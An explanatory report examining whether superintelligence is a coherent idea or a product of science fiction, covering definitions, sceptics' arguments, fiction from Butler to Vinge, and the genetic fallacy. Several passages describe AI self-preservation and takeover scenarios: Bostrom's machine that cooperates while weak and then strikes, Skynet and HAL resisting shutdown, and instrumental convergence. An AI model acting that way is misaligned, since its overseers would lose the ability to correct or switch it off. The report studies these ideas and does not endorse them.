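# Superintelligence: coherent expectation or product of science fiction?

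## What is superintelligence, and what is disputed about it?

Superintelligence, often called ASI (artificial superintelligence), is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human ability in virtually all domains of interest. Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about whether anyone could build it and whether anyone will soon. Some critics think the term has no clear meaning and attribute its public appeal to decades of films and novels.

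Superintelligence would combine the breadth of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a wide margin over people. An AGI is a system roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A narrow superhuman system, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, beats every person at one kind of task but cannot do most others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), notes that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal move on a chessboard in front of its cameras. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), does not count the Go program AlphaGo or the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superintelligence, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

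Real systems do not move neatly through the stages that the three terms suggest. Current models already outperform people in many respects and fall short in others, a profile researchers call jagged. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives.

### Definitions

The best-known early definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine would design better machines, and those better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

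Most writers now use the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it, defining a superintelligence as any kind of intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Bostrom called the wording tentative. In a longer passage, which *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, he also left open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would have conscious experience, so showing that machines cannot feel or understand would not refute his claim. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly proposes in *The Singularity* (2010) to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, arguing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

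These definitions agree on breadth but differ on how far a machine must surpass humans. Good's machine must beat the cleverest person at everything. Bostrom's must beat "humans" at nearly everything, and he does not specify which humans. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and the Google DeepMind researchers require one that outperforms large, well-organised groups of experts. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition and still fall far short of Chalmers's.

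Everyday usage is looser. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often treats AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as interchangeable. In the United States, the official meaning now differs from the scholarly one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition includes spam filters. California's governor told state agencies to keep using the old term,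 and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new one for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". The renaming doesn't change Bostrom's concept, but an American official who announces a superintelligence programme may now be talking about ordinary software.

### The dispute

The sceptical case has two parts, one about meaning and one about fiction. On meaning, Kaplan (2026), who teaches at Stanford, compares intelligence to "beauty" or "virtue" in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, because people judge it but have no agreed way to measure it. If he is right, "far more intelligent than any human" is about as exact as "far more virtuous than any human". He adds that no clear test would distinguish a superintelligent system from today's AI systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of this argument. To give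 general intelligence a single score, one has to divide mental work into types of task, weight each type, and combine the results. Different weights, just as plausible, can produce a very different score.

The literary scholar O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, traces the idea of superintelligence from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics through HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to the novels of William Gibson. He argues that what used to be a thought experiment in stories has become a "quasi-political forecast". The writer Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, describes the self-improving machine as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

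The two parts of the sceptic's argument are stronger together. A term with no fixed content ought to drop out of serious use, but "superintelligence" has not. The sceptic can explain this by saying that people fill the gap with machines they remember from fiction, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Viewers don't ask which tasks HAL was tested on or how those tasks were weighted. On this account, fiction not only popularised the idea of superintelligence but also gave the word its only definite content.

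Defenders reply that a word can be meaningful even if its boundaries are vague. No one can state the height at which a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest is clearly a mountain. Bostrom's definition requires comparing a machine with people in each domain, and if the machine wins by a wide margin in almost all of them, the weight given to each domain hardly affects the verdict. Sceptics can fairly ask whether any real system could do this, but they have to understand what "superintelligence" means in order to ask.

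Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. They list things AI has already done, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They judge it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year, as AI speeds up the research that produces more AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*).

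O'Sullivan's answer to Altman is that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building and selling the systems. That is a good reason to give Altman's word less weight, but it weakens the growth estimates less. Although those estimates also come from people who work for an AI company, they draw on hardware and investment data from outside groups such as Epoch AI, and other people can check the calculations.

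### Four questions

Much of the quarrel comes from treating these as one question:

1. Is the concept of superintelligence coherent?
2. Could such a thing exist?
3. Is it reasonable to expect one, and if so, when?
4. Where did the idea come from?

A coherent and precise definition of superintelligence does not show that anyone could build it. Any engineer can explain what a perpetual motion machine would do, but the laws of thermodynamics make one impossible. A similar example from AI theory is AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that achieves the highest possible score on one formal measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence, but they also note that it is incomputable, meaning that no computer could ever run it exactly.

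Superintelligence could be possible and still never be built. A railway tunnel under the Atlantic would break no law of physics, but that alone is no reason to expect one. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of desire to build it, or active efforts to prevent it. When it might come is a separate question. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers, writing in 2010, put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. No ultraintelligent machine existed by 2000, so Good was wrong about the date, but this doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

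An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is correct. Jules Verne wrote a novel in 1865 in which three men are launched at the Moon from Florida, and in 1968 Apollo 8 carried three men from Florida around the Moon. Physicists proposed the luminiferous ether, a medium in which light waves were supposed to travel, but it does not exist. The idea of superintelligence has mixed origins. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to Good's paper and to a serious warning that Turing gave in 1951, but also calls it a staple of science fiction.

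The four questions are not wholly independent. If superintelligence is incoherent, like a square circle, then it cannot exist and no one should expect it. This is presumably why sceptics like to start with coherence. But a proof of incoherence would have to cover every reasonable version of the concept, and the best available arguments do not try to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence, but they still allow that an AI system could have "outstanding general intelligence" while making errors that few people would make.

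Separating these questions makes it easier to see where a writer shifts from one to another. Newport says that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, and that if they are, many technical innovations are still needed. Those are claims about existence and timing, and evidence could bear on either. His title calls the whole idea a fairy tale, which is a much stronger claim than he argues for. Kaplan observes that everyone knows the scenario from the screen, and moves from there towards concluding that it is baseless. He also gives separate arguments about the technology, which deserve an answer on their own terms.

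The same slide happens on the other side. Altman announces the arrival of superintelligence without specifying what would count as its arrival. The passage Giella quotes from the executive order moves from the impressive abilities of current systems to "a new era of Super Intelligence", then defines the term so broadly that any system would qualify.

Despite his harsher lines, O'Sullivan writes that he does not deny the merits of engaging with superintelligence as Bostrom set it out. He objects to what happened when the idea gained funding, advocates and access to governments. Scholars use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions back in this way. Even if his account of how the vision gained its power is right, it does not establish whether superintelligence will be built.

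### Superintelligence and catastrophe

People who expect superintelligence often also expect it to end badly, and critics tend to attack the two expectations together. This report is about whether it makes sense to expect superintelligence. What it would do to people is a separate question, and answering it requires further premises.

Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger assumes that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligent system benevolent. Bostrom makes this assumption explicit in his "orthogonality thesis", which states that intelligence and morality are independent of each other. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have held instead that a more rational being would understand better what is right and be better able to do it. Someone who accepts the Kantian view can expect superintelligence soon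 without expecting it to be dangerous.

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about future machine intelligence, and 170 of the 549 experts replied. They asked separately when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow, and whether the long-run effect of the first kind of machine would be good or bad. The median respondent gave a 75 per cent chance that the far stronger machines would follow within thirty years of the first kind. But respondents were less sure that the effect of the first kind would be good. On average, they put 52 per cent on a good or extremely good outcome, 31 per cent on a bad or extremely bad one, and the rest on a neutral one.

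Enthusiasts made up much of the sample: 72 of the 170 replies came from participants in conferences on AGI, a group committed to pursuing general AI. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose participants were often critical of large claims for easy progress. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave a median chance of 50 per cent for superintelligence within thirty years, compared with 90 per cent among the AGI participants. The most-cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the whole sample. The AGI participants expected good outcomes more than bad ones, though on average they still put 36 per cent on bad outcomes, against 53 per cent on good ones.

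Newport, by contrast, does not believe that the leading companies can build superintelligent AI, but he expects their pursuit of it to do harm.

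## Did the idea come from science fiction?

The idea came partly from science fiction. Satirists and novelists described machines that surpass people or design better machines decades before computer scientists did. Turing and Good both referred to such writing, but they also had their own arguments. By the mid-1960s, researchers were giving film-makers ideas about thinking computers as well as finding them in stories.

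### Before the computer

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read *The Origin of Species*. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. He argued that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. The successors would feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need someone to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

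Butler was not the only one to take his premises from biology. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, describes a paper that the economist Alfred Marshall read to a Cambridge debating society around 1867. Marshall imagined a machine with a brain of wheels and bands that could learn from experience. It might also build others like itself, with small variations, and natural selection would then act on them. The paper was psychology, not fiction, but it was not published until 1994, so it cannot have influenced many people.

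Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) reached many more readers than the letter, and its "Book of the Machines" is gloomier. In it, machines live on people as parasites, and people work enormously hard to make them "breed better and better" because doing so is profitable. As machines take over more work, human bodies weaken. The machines don't have to plan their own rise, because their owners and builders bring it about.

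The robot uprising came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are biochemical creatures that a factory makes as cheap workers, without feelings or the ability to reproduce. One of the factory's scientists tries giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. The climax is a struggle over the secret formula without which the robots will die out. In *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in popular culture, Goode (2018) calls this the first science-fiction story of a machine rebellion and connects it with the industrial conflicts of the time. The play is a forerunner of *The Terminator*, but it contributed little to the idea of superintelligence, because its plot depends much more on what the robots feel and who holds the formula than on how clever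 the robots are.

That idea developed in American magazines. In *Automata*, which the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in *Weird Tales* in 1929, machines design their own offspring and replace humanity. *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story in *Amazing Stories*, came even closer to Good's intelligence explosion. When invaders from another star attack the Earth, its machines pool the knowledge of their scientific machines in a new brain, F-1, which they build in a day. F-1 wrecks itself making F-2, which decides that F-1 is not worth repairing because F-2's type is better. F-2 eventually builds a globe of pure force, which tells the invaders that its intelligence is beyond their comprehension. One of the last two humans says that a machine "overnight leaps ahead to new heights", while flesh needs thousands of years to advance a step.

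This is recursive self-improvement, though Campbell doesn't call it that, and it appeared thirty-three years before Good's paper. Campbell's machines are also loyal. They fight to save humanity from the invaders but fail, and the invaders wipe people out. The only exception is F-2's first attempt at the globe, which attacks F-2. F-2 destroys it and tries again.

Scientists were speculating too. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal forecast self-reproducing colonies in space whose inhabitants would gradually replace parts of their bodies with synthetic ones. He expected people to keep artificial life as an aid and to let it evolve freely only in experiments. Fiction seems to have come first, though, with the idea of machines that design their own successors. Taylor and Dorin found it in fiction by Wright, Campbell and later Philip K. Dick, but knew of no serious scientific investigation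 of it.

### Turing, Good and the making of HAL

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a BBC radio talk, Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He borrowed the outcome from Butler but gave different reasons for expecting it. Butler's machines gain ground because people keep improving them, while Turing argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In another BBC talk that year, quoted by Wilks, he said that people should feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments.

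It is harder to tell how much Good took from science fiction. Directly after his sentence about the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to be kept under control, he writes, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." Many later quotations leave this remark out, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces it. Good adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He evidently knew stories that made the point, but he doesn't name them there, and the resemblance to Campbell's plot doesn't prove that he had read Campbell. His inference from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any story.

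By then researchers were also influencing film. Good and Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically. HAL, the film's computer, was therefore partly the work of computer researchers, and Good had published his paper on ultraintelligent machines three years before the film came out.

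### Vinge and Bostrom

The critics' best example is Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University and whose fiction on the subject came before his forecast. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recounts how, in his novella *True Names* (1981), a security program that the US government has abandoned gradually becomes self-aware as the networks around it grow more powerful. Two years later, Vinge wrote an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

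Vinge made the forecast famous in a paper he gave at a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a "singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He found the word in a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, and he found the idea of a runaway process in Good's work. He quotes Good's famous passage but replaces its sentences about science fiction with an ellipsis.

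Several of Vinge's illustrations come from fiction. He cites a story by Greg Bear in which the transformation takes only hours. He discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a way to build rules into a machine, but rejects them because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them. He also mentions stories about laws against building a machine in the form of a human mind, but thinks any such law would fail because the economic and military advantages of automation would ensure that someone else built the machine first. The best-known ban of this kind is in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, where it dates from a war on computers called the Butlerian Jihad. Sci Phi Journal explains the name as an allusion to Samuel Butler.

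Vinge instead based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be wrong if single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, or if the philosophers' arguments against thinking machines are sound. In either case, hardware progress would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". He also thought the idea had affected science fiction as much as science fiction had affected the idea. Writers who tried to extrapolate carefully could once set technological marvels millions of years ahead. Now they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations soon led to minds they could not imagine.

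Bostrom's 2014 book turned these scattered arguments into a long treatise. It distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from combining many minds, and from quality of thought. Vinge had already separated speed from quality by asking whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom also describes Good's intelligence explosion with an equation, in which the rate of improvement rises with the effort put into it and falls with the system's resistance to improvement. Wilks considers the equation decorative. In the book's most disputed scenario, a machine cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and reshapes the world to suit its final goals.

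### What films show and what researchers describe

Film-makers have mostly shown humanlike robots rather than superintelligence. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a study by Saffari and colleagues of the 134 science-fiction films rated highest on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots in that study, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those 74 could interact with people at an almost human level. Saffari and colleagues also found a common plot in which people look down on self-aware robots that want to survive, and humanity ends up in conflict with machines that have better minds and stronger bodies. Interacting at an almost human level falls far short of Bostrom's definition, and the usual film robot looks human even if the script makes it cleverer than people.

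Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that people should stop confusing careful accounts of the singularity with science fiction. After helping to edit a volume of essays on the singularity, each with a rebuttal, he concluded that the careful accounts share three features: accelerating change, a break with the past, and superintelligence. He calls these accounts hypotheses and distinguishes them from the "pulp" singularities of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which malevolent machines hunt or enslave people. In the hypotheses, the danger comes from indifference, like that of people who flatten an anthill to build a motorway. Bostrom's standard example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Eden complains that critics often attack the plots of films and attribute them to writers who have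 explicitly rejected them.

He is right about the writers but somewhat unfair to *The Terminator*. skluug, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the dialogue to see why Skynet, the film's military computer, tries to exterminate humanity. In the 1984 film it "saw all people as a threat". In the 1991 sequel its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. It doesn't act out of hatred in either film. Researchers call much the same argument "instrumental convergence". A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Goode also reads Skynet's motive as self-preservation. HAL turns on its crew after they discuss disconnecting it, which HAL regards as a danger to the mission.

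*The Matrix* fits Eden's description better, since one of its machines compares humanity to a plague. Some later films are about machines that are indifferent to people. In *Her*, an artificial companion outgrows the man who loves her and leaves him for the company of other AIs. In *Ex Machina*, a robot leaves her maker's house and abandons her would-be rescuer inside.

The machines in films still differ from Bostrom's superintelligence in two ways. Goode finds that the classic films, from *2001* to *The Matrix*, share a machine that becomes conscious and rebels against the purpose its makers gave it. Bostrom's paperclip machine pursues the goal its programmers gave it, and it may not be conscious. The second difference is how far the machines surpass people. As skluug concedes, Skynet never does anything especially clever, and its war with humanity is a roughly fair fight, presumably because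 the plot requires one. So people who base their idea of superintelligence on *The Terminator* are imagining something much weaker than what Bostrom defined.

### The critics' account of descent

Anyone who objects to the idea of superintelligence because it came from fiction must first show that it did. *Orga is not Mecha*, named after the slang for organic and mechanical beings in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, makes the boldest attempt. It traces the AI industry's warnings about superintelligence to fiction and explains them psychologically, arguing that people who cannot face their responsibility for environmental and social damage fear autonomous machines instead. It also describes a "problematic cycle of fiction directing science", in which *2001* shaped later AI research.

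But by the paper's own account, Kubrick consulted computer scientists while making *2001*, and at first he embraced their vision of evolving, immortal machines. That supports a cycle of influence between fiction and research, but one in which scientists influenced the film before it could influence research. *Erewhon* would be better evidence for the argument than HAL, because Turing himself cited it. The psychological explanation concerns people's motives today, so the order in which books and films appeared can neither confirm nor refute it.

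Popular Science calls belief in the singularity "a secular, SF-based belief system", on the grounds that a science-fiction writer proposed it and that its language comes from science fiction. Vinge's career partly supports this. Yet the article notes that Vinge credited von Neumann, and Good had set out the central argument in a technical series, *Advances in Computers*, twenty-eight years before the NASA symposium. The article's other evidence is a list of failed forecasts. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Minsky gave human-level AI three to eight years. Both forecasts were badly wrong, but researchers made them, so they are a reason to distrust dates from AI laboratories and don't show that the idea came from novels.

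The magazine has a better point about how such stories begin. They tend to skip over how the machine becomes intelligent. Vinge explains the birth of his rogue program in a few paragraphs at the end of *True Names*. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange data and merge within minutes into an all-knowing mind. Skynet simply "got smart". The expectation that computers will wake up once they are fast enough leaves out the same step, and it appears in some passages of Vinge's 1993 paper. The criticism applies less to Good's argument, because he at least names a process, machines designing machines, that other people can examine.

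Wilks accepts that the idea goes back at least to Turing and Good, and makes the narrower claim that science fiction motivated Bostrom's revival of it. He thinks Bostrom's book reads more like science fiction than engineering or philosophy, and he detects "a boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi" in its pictures of monsters carrying off women. But by Wilks's own account, Bostrom had just assured readers that a superintelligence would not have that goal. Wilks also grants that Bostrom mentions no science fiction when he describes the catastrophe. The influences Wilks does name are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and various authors on decision theory and economics.

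The remaining evidence is that Bostrom's machine resembles HAL. As Wilks describes them, both excel at everything and pursue a fixed final goal that the people around them do not share. The resemblance is real, but it is poor evidence that Bostrom got the idea from *2001*. Kubrick had consulted Good about thinking computers, and Bostrom built on Good's paper, so we would expect some resemblance even if Bostrom had never seen the film.

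## Would an origin in fiction be a reason to doubt the idea?

An origin in fiction would show that the idea's popularity is a poor reason to believe it, but not that superintelligence is impossible or even unlikely. Other reasons for expecting superintelligence would be unaffected.

The simplest version of the objection goes like this:

1. The idea of superintelligence comes from science fiction.
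2. Ideas that come from science fiction are unfounded.
3. Therefore the idea of superintelligence is unfounded.

The history from Butler to Vinge makes the first premise partly true. But the second is false, since novelists wrote about people going to the Moon a century before NASA sent anyone there. Philosophers call this mistake, judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it, the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease explains why Marx came to think that workers are alienated, anyone who wants to reject his theory still has to find something wrong with his reasons.

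### The debunking argument

Origins do sometimes matter. If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, the belief is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off-track". A debunking argument tries to show that a belief came from an off-track process and that the people who hold it are therefore not justified. He is mostly interested in evolution and moral beliefs, but the same form fits superintelligence:

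1. People expect superintelligence because of science fiction.
2. Science fiction would have led them to expect it whether or not it was coming.
3. A belief is unjustified if people would have formed it in the same way whether or not it was true.
4. Therefore people are not justified in expecting superintelligence.

This argument is much better. Its second premise is plausible for most films, because a studio can sell tickets to a story about a rebellious computer even if nobody could ever build one. The premise is less plausible for writers who follow the science closely.

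The problem is the first premise, because fiction appearing somewhere in the history of a belief isn't enough to undermine it. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have gone into physics and come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician. That is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, fiction might get a teenager interested in computers, and the teenager might later read Good's paper and find it convincing. A person can also pick up a belief from a film and find good reasons for it afterwards. The debunking argument therefore works against people who have nothing to go on except films and the fact that everyone has heard of the idea, but not against someone who relies on measurements of computing power.

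Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. A person who chose a belief by tossing a coin might still be right. Debunking can also apply to both sides of a dispute. Someone who thinks superintelligence is silly because *The Terminator* was silly also got that opinion from a film.

### What popularity is worth

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Suppose that, before considering how popular the idea is, Anna thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will build a superintelligence this century. Suppose also that fiction gives the idea an 80 per cent chance of becoming popular if it is true, and the same 80 per cent chance if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

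(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30

Anna should keep her estimate at 30 per cent, because the idea's popularity is not evidence for or against it.

She might still have to lower her estimate if she had been counting the idea's popularity as evidence. Say she used to think the idea had an 80 per cent chance of catching on if true and 40 per cent if false. Its popularity would have raised her estimate from 30 to about 46 per cent. When she learns that fiction would have made it popular whether or not it was true, she should go back to 30.

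To bring Anna's estimate below 30 per cent, a critic would have to show that fiction spreads false ideas better than true ones. If a true idea had a 40 per cent chance of becoming popular and a false one had an 80 per cent chance, her estimate would fall to about 18 per cent. There is some reason to think that fiction favours false details. Bostrom pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, though this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. This is a reason to doubt the robot war, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence.

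### Why stories mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, also cautions against learning about it from stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that people usually respond to talk of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argues that even a careful novelist isn't making a forecast, because a forecaster spreads probability over many possible futures and a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero has a 30 per cent probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20 per cent an iron crowbar, and 45 per cent a black discus from Stonehenge.

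Yudkowsky thinks people treat the *Terminator* films as if they were historical precedents, even though they don't believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films, but people still object that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a character from one of Vinge's novels as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. He indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

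Detail also makes stories more persuasive, but each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In one experiment, 68 per cent of subjects made this mistake about President Reagan's policies.

In a typical film plot, an army puts a computer in charge of its missiles, the computer starts making its own plans, its operators try to switch it off, it launches the missiles, and the survivors organise a resistance. If each of these five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the whole plot would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The plot would therefore be unlikely even though each step was likely.

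Believers want vivid details too. The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* asks for a description that would frighten the reader as much as being in an enclosure with a lion. Such a description might get people to take a real danger seriously, but it wouldn't be evidence that the danger exists.

Sceptics sometimes misuse the same arithmetic. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the objection of Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, that doomsday scenarios all involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gives an example of how this reasoning can go wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Once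 Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, compared with 74 per cent in prediction markets.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. People forget that if the early stages go well, the later ones become more likely. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they are reluctant to call any single stage nearly certain, so they can make anything look improbable by adding stages. Overlooking other routes can make a big difference by itself. If two independent routes to an outcome each have a 33 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 55 per cent.

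Some readers objected to calling this a fallacy, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament multiplied stages all the time. They have a point, since the multiplication is correct if the numbers are. The film plot needs all five steps, so 33 per cent is the right answer for it. But superintelligence doesn't need missiles or a resistance, so that figure doesn't apply to it.

### Dismissing an idea because it sounds like fiction

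In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to the summary that Yampolskiy quotes, the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", including the intelligence explosion. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the subject and may have had good reasons for its scepticism, but the fact that science-fiction authors hold a view is not a good reason to doubt it.

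Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) is about the mistake of dismissing predictions because they sound absurd. In one of his examples, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that it would be possible within a few years to send the human voice across the Atlantic, which the prosecutors called absurd. Engineers did it in 1915. Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd did worse than they would have by saying "I don't know".

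That is probably too strong. As one reader replied, we remember the absurd predictions that came true and forget the ones that didn't. Another reader's more modest point seems right. Calling a prediction absurd means giving it a chance of 1 per cent or less, which is a serious mistake if one in ten such predictions comes true. So sounding like fiction is a reason to doubt an idea somewhat more, but not to rule it out.

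### Atomic bombs, rockets and nanomachines

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Wells had been following the science. A passage quoted by The Technium, a blog, names real scientists, Ramsay, Rutherford and Soddy, who were already discussing how to release the energy inside atoms. But Wells didn't know how to release it, and his inventor succeeds by "induction, intuition, and luck".

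The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and was impressed, but took it for fiction. In September 1933 he read that Rutherford had dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". While crossing a London street soon afterwards, Szilard thought of a way to produce it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. This idea could not have come from Wells, because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, as The New York Review of Books notes.

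Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. He suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. By December 1938 he had given up and written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn looked for the extra neutrons and found them in an afternoon.

Although Wells's novel stayed the same, a sensible observer would have thought atomic bombs unlikely in 1932, more likely in 1933, less likely by the end of 1938, and much more likely in March 1939.

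*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a different lesson, suggesting that Enrico Fermi doubted Szilard's concerns because the idea just felt crazy to him. Fermi said "Nuts!" when he heard them, then explained that he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and the supplement asks what physical argument he had for that figure. This seems unfair, because Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and was soon running his own experiment to look for the neutrons. His 10 per cent was a guess about something nobody had measured yet.

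The critics of spaceflight had less excuse, because they could have worked out from Newton's laws that a rocket moves forward by throwing its exhaust backwards. In January 1920 the New York Times mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for proposing that a rocket could work in space. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the paper thought that a rocket needed air to push against and accused Goddard of not knowing what schoolchildren learn. The Times printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off for the Moon. The correction, reproduced by Gizmodo, said that further investigation had "confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton".

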